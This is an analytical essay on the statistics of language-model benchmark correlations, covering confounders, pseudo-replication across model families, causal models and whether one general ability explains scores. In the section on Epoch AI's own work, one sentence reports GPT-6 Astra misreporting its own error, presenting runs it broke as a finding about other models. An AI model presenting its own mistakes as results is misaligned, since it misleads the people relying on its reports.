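Two other projects provide partial evidence. *MathArena* (2025) tests models on recent mathematics competitions and found rank correlations above 0.8 between three of the competitions, but they all test the same subject. *ForecastBench* (2024) asks about events that haven't happened yet, so the answers cannot have leaked. Models with higher Chatbot Arena ratings made more accurate forecasts, as did models trained with more compute. The correlation between compute and forecasting error was −0.67, but the p-value of 0.046 implies a sample of only about nine models.

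Even a benchmark newer than the models may contain old material. *BenchChecker* (2026) examined 580 code repositories created after the reported training cutoffs of three models. For each model, it flagged 68 to 82 repositories as probably memorised, with a p-value below 0.05. Chance alone would produce about 29 flags per model. The rest may reflect real memorisation, since new repositories often reuse older code.

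## How can a study separate these explanations?

Every control described so far removes part of the correlation between benchmarks, but none removes the effect of exactly one cause. Compute, algorithms, training data and test preparation all changed over the same years, so a researcher has to decide what causes what before choosing which variables to adjust for.

A causal diagram helps to separate these explanations. Developers choose how much compute to buy, which algorithms to use, what text to collect and how thoroughly to prepare a model for tests. In the diagram, an arrow runs from each of these choices to the score on each benchmark, because changing any of them could change the scores. Release date has no arrow to the scores, because a model finished in March but held back until September would score the same. Date correlates with scores only because developers' choices have changed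 over the years. As Zhu puts it, release date "stands in for everything that arrives with newer models".

The diagram also has no arrows between benchmarks, because a high law score doesn't cause a high mathematics score. A correlation between the two must therefore come from shared causes, from how models were selected for the sample, or from chance.

### Confounders, mediators and selection effects

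A confounder is a common cause of two things that distorts an estimate of how one affects the other. Suppose a researcher estimates how much compute raises scores by comparing high-compute and low-compute models. Developers with bigger budgets can buy more compute, but they can also spend more on good training text and on preparing for tests. Budget is therefore a confounder, and the researcher would wrongly attribute the gains from better text and preparation to compute. Comparing models of several sizes from one developer removes most of this problem.

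Controlling for a mediator, a variable on the path between a cause and its effect, can hide that effect. For example, more compute lowers a model's error in predicting text, which raises its benchmark scores. If a researcher compares only models with equal error, compute may seem to make no difference, even if it caused all of the improvement. The Epoch Capabilities Index would be an even worse control, because Epoch AI calculates it from the benchmark scores. Its median correlation with the benchmarks in the matrix is 0.90.

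General ability, if it exists, mediates the effect of developers' choices on scores. If it is also what rose over time, detrending scores by date removes much of what the researcher wants to measure. Krakauer's figures are compatible with this. Date explained about 60% of the variance in each benchmark, and detrending lowered the average correlation from about 0.88 to 0.71. If a single ability caused the entire 0.88 correlation, it would account for 88% of each benchmark's variance, and date would explain 0.60 / 0.88 = 68% of the variance in ability. The correlation after detrending would be (0.88 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.70, close to the 0.71 Krakauer found. In that case, the two thirds of the correlation attributed to date would be due entirely to general ability.

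A detrended correlation is still useful, but it shows only whether models that are good at mathematics for their age also tend to be good at law for their age.

A selection effect arises when models' scores affect which models are included in a sample, as in the many studies that include only leading models. If two benchmarks correlate at 0.73 across all models, and scores follow a bell curve, the correlation is only 0.40 among the half of models with the highest combined scores and 0.04 among the top tenth. The correlation falls because a model that is weak on one benchmark must be strong on the other to qualify, as with LiveBench's 15 best models.

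Developers also select which models to release. Kearns warns that companies may release only the models that do well in their internal tests, and cites evidence that selective reporting has distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena. A researcher can't undo that selection, but can avoid adding to it by choosing models with a rule that doesn't depend on scores, such as including every model above a certain size released in a given year.

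### How many independent models are there?

Standard statistical tests treat each row of a score matrix as separate evidence, but many rows on open leaderboards come from the same few base models. Hardy and colleagues call this problem "pseudo-replication". Fine-tuned versions of one base model also have the same pretraining corpus.

Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview several people from each household. Their standard correction, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies to test prompts written from the same template, also works for models:

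effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)c)

Here n is the number of models, m is the number per base model, and c is the correlation between the scores of two models with the same base. The formula follows from the variance of an average. If m scores each have variance v, the variance of their sum is the total of m variances of size v and m(m − 1) covariances of size cv. Dividing by m² gives the variance of their average, v(1 + (m − 1)c) / m, which is 1 + (m − 1)c times the variance for independent scores.

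With 600 models, 20 per base model and c = 0.8, the effective sample size is 600 / 16.2, or about 37. If all 600 models were independent, a measured correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval from 0.44 to 0.56. With an effective sample size of 37, the interval runs from 0.21 to 0.71. Collecting more fine-tuned versions of the same 30 base models hardly helps, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 30 / 0.8 = 37.5.

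Strictly speaking, the formula applies only to averages. For the correlation between two unrelated benchmarks, it uses the product of the two benchmarks' values of c in place of c, which gives an effective sample size of about 46 in this example.

Unequal group sizes reduce the effective number of independent models much further. Suppose 310 of the 600 models come from one base model, and ten come from each of the other 29. A plain average over all 600 is then only about as precise as an average over five independent models, because one family dominates it. Giving every base model equal weight raises this number to about 37.

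A researcher can also calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole model families instead of single models. Clustered standard errors are another option, but they tend to be too small when there are few clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a usual minimum of about 50 clusters. It warns that with 11 to 20 models, tests designed for a 5% false positive rate can have a rate of 8% to 12%.

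Hardy and colleagues handle the problem by letting average ability differ between leaderboard contributors. Contributors accounted for about 9% of the variance in scores, compared with 4% for architecture. A strong general factor remained after this adjustment and still rose steeply with model size. But the adjustment only partly substitutes for grouping by base model, since one contributor can fine-tune several base models and many contributors can use the same one.

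### Finding a model's relatives

Grouping by base model requires knowing each model's parent, but *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) found that over 60% of models on Hugging Face lacked this information. It proposed reconstructing family trees from the models' weights. *PhyloLM* (2024) needs only the text that models generate, so it also works for closed models. It borrows a method from genetics, treating each prompt as a gene and each continuation as a variant, and it recovered known relationships between open models.

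Real model families are large and complicated. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that one base model from IBM had 146 descendants over up to five generations. Merged models have more than one parent, so they don't fit into a tree. Some reconstruction methods also assume that no intermediate model is missing (*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, 2026), which is unlikely to hold for models taken from a leaderboard.

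Different measures of relatedness can also give different results. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared its own measure with PhyloLM's on 30 models, and the two ranked pairs of models differently. It is therefore worth checking whether a result holds when the models are grouped differently.

### The base model as a common cause

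In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) treat the base model as a hidden common cause of every score. It is hidden because the "Base model" column on Hugging Face's second leaderboard usually names another fine-tuned model. The researchers used the other columns to identify the original base for 3,360 of the leaderboard's 4,576 models.

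Some of their scores, shown here as percentages, illustrate the difference between changing the base model and fine-tuning it:

| Model | BIG-Bench Hard | IFEval | MATH | GPQA | MuSR | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, base | 46 | 12 | 5 | 33 | 37 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 61 | 36 | 29 | 40 | 45 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned on IFEval | 63 | 55 | 32 | 36 | 43 | 52 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, average of instruction-tuned versions | 64 | 82 | 55 | 32 | 41 | 49 |

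Switching from the Llama base model to the Qwen one raises all six scores. Instruction tuning greatly raises IFEval and MATH scores, barely changes BIG-Bench Hard, and lowers the other three. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned four base models on IFEval, which raised their IFEval scores by an average of 30 points and changed the average score on each of the other benchmarks by at most 2 points in either direction. In this small sample, the positive correlations come from differences between base models, and fine-tuning mostly weakens them.

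A leaderboard mixes the two. If base models account for a share c of the variance on both benchmarks, the overall correlation is

r = c · r_between + (1 − c) · r_within

where r_between is the correlation between the averages of the families, and r_within is the correlation among models with the same base. With c = 0.8, a correlation of 0.8 between families and 0.2 within them gives 0.68 overall. A researcher who reports only the 0.68 hides the fact that fine-tuning barely moves the two scores together. Reporting both correlations costs nothing, and r_within is especially informative, because neither the pretraining corpus nor pretraining compute can contribute to it.

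Jin and colleagues also found that fine-tuned models vary in different ways depending on their base model. They ran a separate principal component analysis for each of the eight most common base models and compared the first three components. For five of the eight, including both Llama and Qwen models, these components spanned nearly the same space. Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B differed clearly from those five. The researchers also hid some scores of models based on Qwen2.5-14B, and predicted them more accurately using only models with that base than using the whole leaderboard. Correlations measured on models with one base may therefore not hold for models with another.

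They next build a causal model of the abilities themselves, which is more speculative. They assume three hidden capabilities that can influence one another, and treat fine-tuning as an intervention on them. An algorithm then searches for a single set of capabilities that fits several base models at once. In the resulting model, a general capability, measured mainly by BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro, influences instruction following, which in turn influences mathematics.

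The chain fits four base models well, but Jin and colleagues had to leave out a fifth, Qwen2-7B, and they warn that the causal conclusions apply only to those four. Their experiment had mixed results for the last link in the chain. Fine-tuning on IFEval raised MATH scores by 5 and 3 points for the two Qwen models, left Llama-3-8B's score unchanged, and lowered Gemma-2-9B's by a point.

### What each control removes

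Within a model family, a study can compare different sizes from one developer, which usually share most of their training data but differ in compute. It can also compare fine-tuned versions of one base model, which have identical pretraining and differ only in their later training.

| Control | What it removes | What it leaves | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detrending | Everything that changed steadily with date, including real gains in ability | Differences between models of the same age, especially in size | Progress doesn't follow a straight line |
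| Matching on compute | Differences in pretraining compute | Corpus, algorithms and test preparation | Leading developers rarely publish their compute |
| Several sizes from one developer | Most differences in corpus, methods and date | Compute | Few sizes per family |
| Fine-tuned versions of one base model | All differences in pretraining | Fine-tuning, including test preparation | Parents are often undocumented |
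| Release cohorts | Most of the date trend | Differences between models of the same age | Few models per cohort |
| Equal fine-tuning | Most differences in familiarity with the tests | Corpus, compute and lasting differences in ability | Needs access to the models and suitable training questions |
| New benchmarks | Leaked questions | Everything else, including practice on similar tasks | Older models often have no scores |

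The right control depends on the question. A researcher who wants to know how much test preparation contributes can fine-tune every model equally and compare the correlations before and after, with no need to adjust for date. To measure the effect of differences between corpora, it is better to hold compute fixed and not adjust for date, because corpora have changed over time and the adjustment would remove part of their effect.

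Adding every available control is rarely a good idea, because each one uses up information and several together may leave little besides noise. The result can also be hard to interpret. For example, among 58 models with known compute, Zhu found that adjusting for date lowered the first factor's share of the common variance by 16.5 points, but adjusting for both date and compute lowered it by only 9.3.

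Zhu attributes this to overlap between the two variables, since later models are also larger. Overlap could explain why compute adds little, but not why the drop shrinks, because two variables together always explain at least as much of each benchmark's variance as either alone. The first factor's share can still rise because it is a ratio, and the second adjustment may remove more from the other factors than from the first. The share is therefore a poor measure of how much a control has removed. The average correlation, together with the variance explained in each benchmark, is easier to interpret.

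### Problems in the score matrix

Which scores are missing depends on when the models were released. In Krakauer's matrix, 77% of models have a score on MMLU, which dates from 2020, but only 21% have one on SWE-bench Verified, which didn't exist when the early models came out. Correlations between different pairs of benchmarks therefore cover different spans of years, and a wide span raises the correlation.

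Using only models with every score means that all the correlations are computed on the same models, but it shrinks the sample and changes its makeup. Zhu started with 548 entries and ended with 96. Most of the losses came from three costly benchmarks of professional and multi-step work, so the 96 are models that someone considered worth the cost of testing. Predicting the missing scores statistically keeps more models but risks circularity, because the usual methods assume that a few dimensions explain all the scores. The completed matrix will therefore look more one-dimensional than the real one.

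Mixing scores from different test setups can raise correlations, but only slightly if the models' scores differ widely. Krakauer combined developers' own reports with third-party tests. Suppose half the models have scores from setups that add 5 points on every benchmark. This adds 5² / 4 = 6.25 to the covariance between each pair of benchmarks. The correlation rises by only about 0.03 if scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, but by 0.25 if the models are closely matched, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Zhu avoids this problem by taking all scores from one evaluator.

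Ceilings lower correlations because, when most models score close to 100%, the real differences between them shrink while random error remains. Suppose the random error on a benchmark has a standard deviation of 2 points, and the standard deviation of the models' true scores falls from 10 points to 2. Real differences then make up 50% of the variance instead of 96%, and a correlation of 0.73 with another benchmark drops to about 0.53. Krakauer suggests tracking the standard deviation of scores among models released at about the same time, and treating a benchmark as saturated when this approaches zero. Zhu cites a study of sixty benchmarks in which nearly half were saturated, with older benchmarks more often affected.

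Several of these problems can occur together. Krakauer reports a correlation of 0.04 between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, and takes this as a sign that coding and hard general knowledge are nearly independent. But MMLU-Pro came out in 2024, when the best models already scored above 90% on HumanEval. The comparison probably covers only a few recent models, with HumanEval nearly saturated, so a low correlation would be unsurprising even if the two skills were closely related.

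### An experiment that would separate the causes

The most informative experiment would be to train a model on each corpus at each level of compute, with the same architecture and training method throughout. Leaderboards include only the models developers happened to build, so if nobody trained a model with the same compute on a different corpus, statistical adjustment cannot reveal how it would have scored.

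A workable version might train 120 models, with two training runs for each combination of 20 corpora and three levels of compute (10²¹, 3 × 10²¹ and 10²² operations). Together they would take 5.6 × 10²³ operations, about the same as the Apple researchers used to train one seven-billion-parameter model on each of nine ordinary corpora. The corpora should differ in quality and in their mix of subjects, as real ones do. Two should be halves of one web crawl with no documents in common, to show whether it matters that models learn from the same pages or only that their text covers the same subjects.

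The tests should cover at least five subjects, and people should write them after the training text has been collected. They should be easy enough for the smallest models to score above chance and hard enough that the largest don't get near-perfect scores. Each test also needs its own training questions, so researchers can score every model before and after equal fine-tuning. Scores on older public benchmarks would provide a comparison. To measure the effect of preparation directly, the researchers could mix instruction data into the pretraining text in one of the two runs for each combination.

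Because every corpus appears at every level of compute, the two don't overlap as they do on a leaderboard. The covariance between any two tests splits cleanly into a part from compute, a part from the corpus and a remainder. The candidate explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| Growing compute | On each corpus, scores in all subjects rise with compute. At a fixed level of compute, different subjects hardly correlate across corpora. |
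| Some corpora are better overall | At a fixed level of compute, the same corpora lead in most subjects. |
| Models learn from the same documents | The two halves of the crawl produce different strengths, and pooling their models weakens the correlations. |
| Test preparation | Models trained with instruction data lead in most subjects, and equal fine-tuning removes the lead. |
| Leaked questions | Older public benchmarks correlate more strongly than new tests of the same subjects and difficulty. |
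| Other improvements over time, such as better algorithms | Correlations in the grid are much weaker than among real models with the same spread of compute and corpora. |

More than one of these explanations could be true. Retraining some of the models with 2023 methods would test the last one directly.

The grid alone would not show how much of the correlation among real models comes from compute, because that depends on how widely compute varies among them. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points on one test and 20 on another. In the grid, log10 compute has a variance of 0.17, so compute adds 10 × 20 × 0.17 = 34 to the covariance between the two scores. Among real models whose log10 compute has a standard deviation of 1, it would add 200. To estimate compute's contribution among real models, a researcher should take the slopes from the grid and the variance of log10 compute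 from released models.

The number of corpora also limits precision. The six models trained on each corpus share its peculiarities, so for questions about corpora, the 120 models give an effective sample close to 20. With 20 corpora, a correlation of 0.5 has a confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.77. The study could therefore distinguish a correlation near zero from one as high as 0.73, but it couldn't measure a moderate correlation accurately.

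The DataDecide models already form a grid of this kind, and scoring them on new tests would take far less compute than training a new set of models. They are small, so the tests would have to be fairly easy.

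## Is what remains one ability, or developers improving everything at once?

Benchmark scores still correlate after researchers adjust for release date, model size or test preparation. Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce this pattern. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can raise only that ability, and doing so makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving each takes its own work. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers do all of that work.

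AI has at times resembled each of these worlds. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models were trained only to predict the next word of web text, yet they overtook specialised systems on many language tasks.

In the deep world, where one general ability underlies the scores, progress should carry over to tasks that nobody prepared a model for. In the contingent world, where developers improve each ability separately, "every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for", as Epoch AI puts it. Models could still improve at nearly everything, but only while developers can afford the data and compute for each ability.

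### Why the scores look the same in both worlds

The equation used earlier for benchmark scores fits both worlds. It gives model i's score on benchmark j as a_j + b_j · x_i + e_ij. In the deep world, x_i is the model's general ability and e_ij is noise. For the contingent world, suppose B_i is the overall effort behind a model and d_ij is the extra priority its developer gives to ability j. Then

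score(i, j) = a_j + b_j · (B_i + d_ij) = a_j + b_j · B_i + b_j · d_ij

The effort explanation has the same form as the ability explanation, with effort in place of ability and priorities in place of noise. If the standard deviation of effort is twice that of priorities, two benchmarks correlate at 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8, the same as when general ability varies twice as much as the noise. Controlling for date and size doesn't separate the two explanations, because developers can put different amounts of effort into models of the same age and size.

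The part of the scores that the main dimension doesn't explain is more informative. It should be noise if the main dimension is a single ability, but it should reflect each developer's priorities if the main dimension comes from developers improving everything at once.

### The Claude component

Epoch AI looked for such a pattern with a principal component analysis of the scores behind its capabilities index. It kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and used each model's best result across reasoning settings. It filled in missing scores by converting scores to log-odds and averaging across the five most similar models, with more weight on closer matches.

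The first component captured about half the variance. All its weights were positive, and the twelve largest ranged only from 0.19 to 0.30, so it is close to a plain average. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found a much larger share, 78% to 90%, in their small complete blocks. The wider range of tasks here, which includes video and computer use, probably explains part of the difference, and errors in the filled-in scores may explain some of the rest. If Epoch AI standardised the scores, a share of about half means that the average correlation was below 0.5.

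The second component, which Epoch AI calls "Claudiness", was borderline significant in a parallel analysis. It has positive weights on tests of models acting as agents, such as doing office work (0.42), operating a computer (0.35 and 0.37) and playing the factory-building game Factorio (0.33). Its largest negative weights are on two vision tests (−0.35 and −0.28) and the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26). The five models that score highest on it are all Anthropic's Claude models. The five lowest are all from OpenAI and range from the small GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5, so scores on this component are more closely related to the developer than to the model's overall strength.

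Claudiness is some evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. But Epoch AI says the evidence is not very strong. The method used to fill in missing scores may also have exaggerated the component. If the models most similar to a Claude model are usually other Claude models, the method copies one model's measured strength at computer use to others that nobody tested. Claudiness is also hard to reconcile with a strict deep world, in which specialisation is impossible, but it fits easily with one dominant ability plus a little specialisation.

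Much newer models show a similar contrast. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports separate versions of Epoch AI's index for mathematics and software engineering. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 in software engineering. The best models have recently improved by three points roughly every two and a half months. Developers' priorities affect the scores, but their effects are small compared with the improvement shared by all the leading models.

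### Tests of unusual abilities

Epoch AI proposes a more direct check, which is to find a benchmark that has not leaked and that measures something unusual, and see whether it correlates with the general dimension. It should if models have one underlying ability, but much less if developers are improving many separate abilities at once, because no developer would have worked on that one. It is hard to know what is unusual for a model when its training data are secret. New benchmarks also tend to attract attention when the best models do badly on them, which biases the choice of tests.

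Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) come closest to such a check in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. They first analysed the scores of 156 models on ten standard benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76. The scores came from Artificial Analysis, as Zhu's did, so this doesn't independently confirm Zhu's result. The analysis also doesn't adjust for release date or model size.

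Haznitrama and colleagues then gave ten models a new benchmark, NeuroCognition, adapted from three psychological tests. In Raven's matrices, the model works out the missing cell of a three-by-three pattern. In a spatial memory test, it searches boxes for hidden tokens without reopening boxes it can already rule out. In the Wisconsin card sorting test, it has to discover a sorting rule that changes without warning. Each test has text and image versions.

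The overall NeuroCognition score correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on 11 standard benchmarks. All ten models came out in 2025, so improvement over time can explain less of this correlation than it does in samples that span many years. But differences in size or budget could still produce it, and with only ten models, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.50 to 0.97. The tests may also be fairly familiar to the models, since psychologists have written about them for decades and the training data probably includes descriptions of how they work, even if it doesn't include the particular puzzles.

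The image version of Raven's matrices, by contrast, had almost no correlation with the standard benchmarks (0.09) but correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI 2, a test of abstract visual puzzles. This is some evidence of a separate ability, but it is weak, because the 0.87 is based on six models and is compatible with anything from 0.20 to 0.99. Another possible explanation is that some models reason well but misread pictures, so they do worse on image puzzles than their general ability suggests. On one version of the box-searching test, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when a text description accompanied the image, although the text added no new information. Vision tests also had large negative weights in Epoch AI's second component.

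### Epoch AI's own work

Developers are also less likely to have prepared models for real work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on jobs that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marked the results against the standards they set for employees. A score of 65% means that a model's output met 65% of the requirements, and only output scoring 100% would be acceptable without revision. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round covered six models and 11 tasks.

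Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which were close on the capabilities index, both averaged 65%. Models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs produced no answer, then reported the failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

Hong (2026) tested their successors, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, along with four other models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six met the employee standard, not even the two with the highest index scores.

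Falling short of the standard is compatible with both explanations, since a single general ability could be too low for the job. If one ability determined everything, models with equal index scores should be about equally good at Epoch AI's work, but the October tie is a weak test of that because it covers only 11 tasks. Suppose the gap between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points. The average gap then has a standard error of 7.5 points, so a tie is compatible with a true difference of about 15 points in either direction. A single pair of models also can't establish how closely work and index scores correlate.

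### Abilities that help one another

Psychologists have studied a third possibility besides the two worlds. In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed that mental abilities start out separate but strengthen one another as a child develops. For example, a large vocabulary makes it easier to follow an argument, and good reasoning makes it easier to work out what a new word means. They called this mutualism, after the ecologists' term for species that benefit each other. Mutualism can explain correlations between tests without a general ability or the shared elements in Thomson's sampling theory.

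A simplified version shows how it works. Let K₁ and K₂ be the levels that two abilities would reach by themselves, and let m be the help that each gives the other. When development ends, the levels are

x₁ = K₁ + m · x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + m · x₁

Substituting one equation into the other gives x₁ = (K₁ + m · K₂) / (1 − m²), and the same for x₂ with K₁ and K₂ exchanged. Each ability now depends on both K₁ and K₂. If these are unrelated across individuals and vary equally, the correlation between the two abilities is

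r = 2m / (1 + m²)

With m = 0.5, the correlation is 0.8. A smaller m is enough when there are more abilities. With five, m = 0.17 gives an average correlation of 0.71 and a first component that explains 77% of the variance. Krakauer found the same values for five benchmarks after removing the effect of release date. A dominant factor can therefore appear even when no single cause acts on all the abilities.

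Language models could work this way if learning one skill reduces the training needed to learn others. For example, Marosi and Antal's advanced chess models needed far fewer lessons on replying to check than untrained ones did.

The three accounts differ in what should happen when a developer works on one ability alone. In the deep world, the developer can improve that ability only by improving everything. In the contingent world, the other abilities do not change. In the mutualism example with five abilities, extra work that raises one by 10 points raises each of the others by about 3.5, but only if they are still being trained and can benefit from the improvement.

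### Does training in one domain improve others?

Researchers can test this with reinforcement learning by training a model on one kind of problem and measuring its other abilities before and after. Developers are investing heavily in specialised training environments for particular industries. Epoch AI considers this investment stronger evidence for the contingent world than Claudiness, but notes that such training might still carry over well to other tasks.

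Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems and tested them on 18 benchmarks. Their published scores give these average changes, in points:

| Benchmarks | Qwen3-14B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (4) | +12.1 | +2.2 |
| Coding (3) | +2.8 | +0.4 |
| Knowledge and planning (5) | +2.7 | −0.4 |
| General (6) | +4.3 | +2.1 |
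| General, without CoQA (5) | −3.2 | −2.7 |

On CoQA, a reading test, Qwen rose from 12% to 54% and Gemma from 52% to 79%. The test scores answers by how much their wording overlaps with a reference answer, so these jumps may mostly reflect a change in how the models phrase their answers. Both models got worse at following instructions and at refusing harmful requests. On 8 of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, one model improved and the other declined.

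Qwen's gains in coding and knowledge were less than a quarter of its gain in mathematics. Those gains are larger than they could be in a strictly contingent world, but they fall far short of a general improvement. Gemma is a weaker test because it had already been instruction-trained and improved little even at mathematics.

Cheng and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen with 5,000 coding problems added to the mathematics. Its average gain on the mathematics benchmarks was 19 points, compared with 12 without them. Mutualism predicts that skills trained together will help each other in this way. But there was only one run of each version, so the difference could partly be luck.

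Cheng and colleagues propose that the results are mixed because reinforcement learning mainly changes which strategies a model prefers. A strategy rewarded on mathematics problems helps with another task if it works there too, and hurts if it replaces the one that task needs. On 240 questions, the trained Qwen model used an average of 2.7 different strategies per question, down from 3.2 before training. But 13% of its answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the original model's 16 attempts at the same question, so the training did more than narrow its choices.

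Training transfers less well in agents that act over many steps. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained versions of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model in one of four environments (online shopping, a box-pushing puzzle, household tasks or a simulated laboratory), then tested them in the other three. When they started from a model that had already practised in three of the four, training raised success in the chosen environment by an average of 36 points, but lowered it in all 12 comparisons with other environments, by an average of 4 points.

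Earlier practice protected some abilities. After training on the puzzle, a model that had seen examples of shopping in earlier fine-tuning lost 11% of its success rate at shopping, while a model without those examples lost 56%. The examples did not include the puzzle. After training on shopping, the success rate at the puzzle fell by 36% for the model that had seen the examples and rose by 2% for the one that had not. This is close to what we would expect in the contingent world, where each ability needs its own place in the training.

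These losses can be avoided. Liu and colleagues added irrelevant details to the shopping environment, so the model had to pick out what mattered. After this training, it succeeded at 26% of household tasks, compared with 17% after training without the added details and 22% before either kind of training. Training can therefore fail to transfer because the environment is narrow, as well as because the abilities are separate.

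Some training methods also transfer better than others. *ROSS* (2026) took a model already trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning and retrained it on solutions from that same run, which raised its scores on every coding and instruction-following benchmark measured. Imitating all the successful solutions worked even better, adding about 4 points on each of three such benchmarks. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved other skills better than supervised fine-tuning did, but brought only limited gains outside mathematics.

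Pretraining may determine which fields can benefit from training in others. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of training environments, reports that fields with little coverage in pretraining, such as abstract logic, benefit least from training in other fields. On this view, reinforcement learning mostly brings out what a model has already learned from its pretraining text. That would fit the earlier evidence that larger models had lower losses on every test in the table from Mayilvahanan and colleagues, and that Jin and colleagues' fine-tuning on one benchmark hardly changed results on the others. Broad improvement seems to come mainly from pretraining, with later training adding abilities closer to one at a time.

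The transfer experiments with published scores used models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, usually trained on one domain at a time. Leading developers train much larger models on many domains together, which gives training in one domain more opportunity to improve performance in others. This broad training also makes transfer harder for outsiders to detect, because few untrained abilities remain to test.
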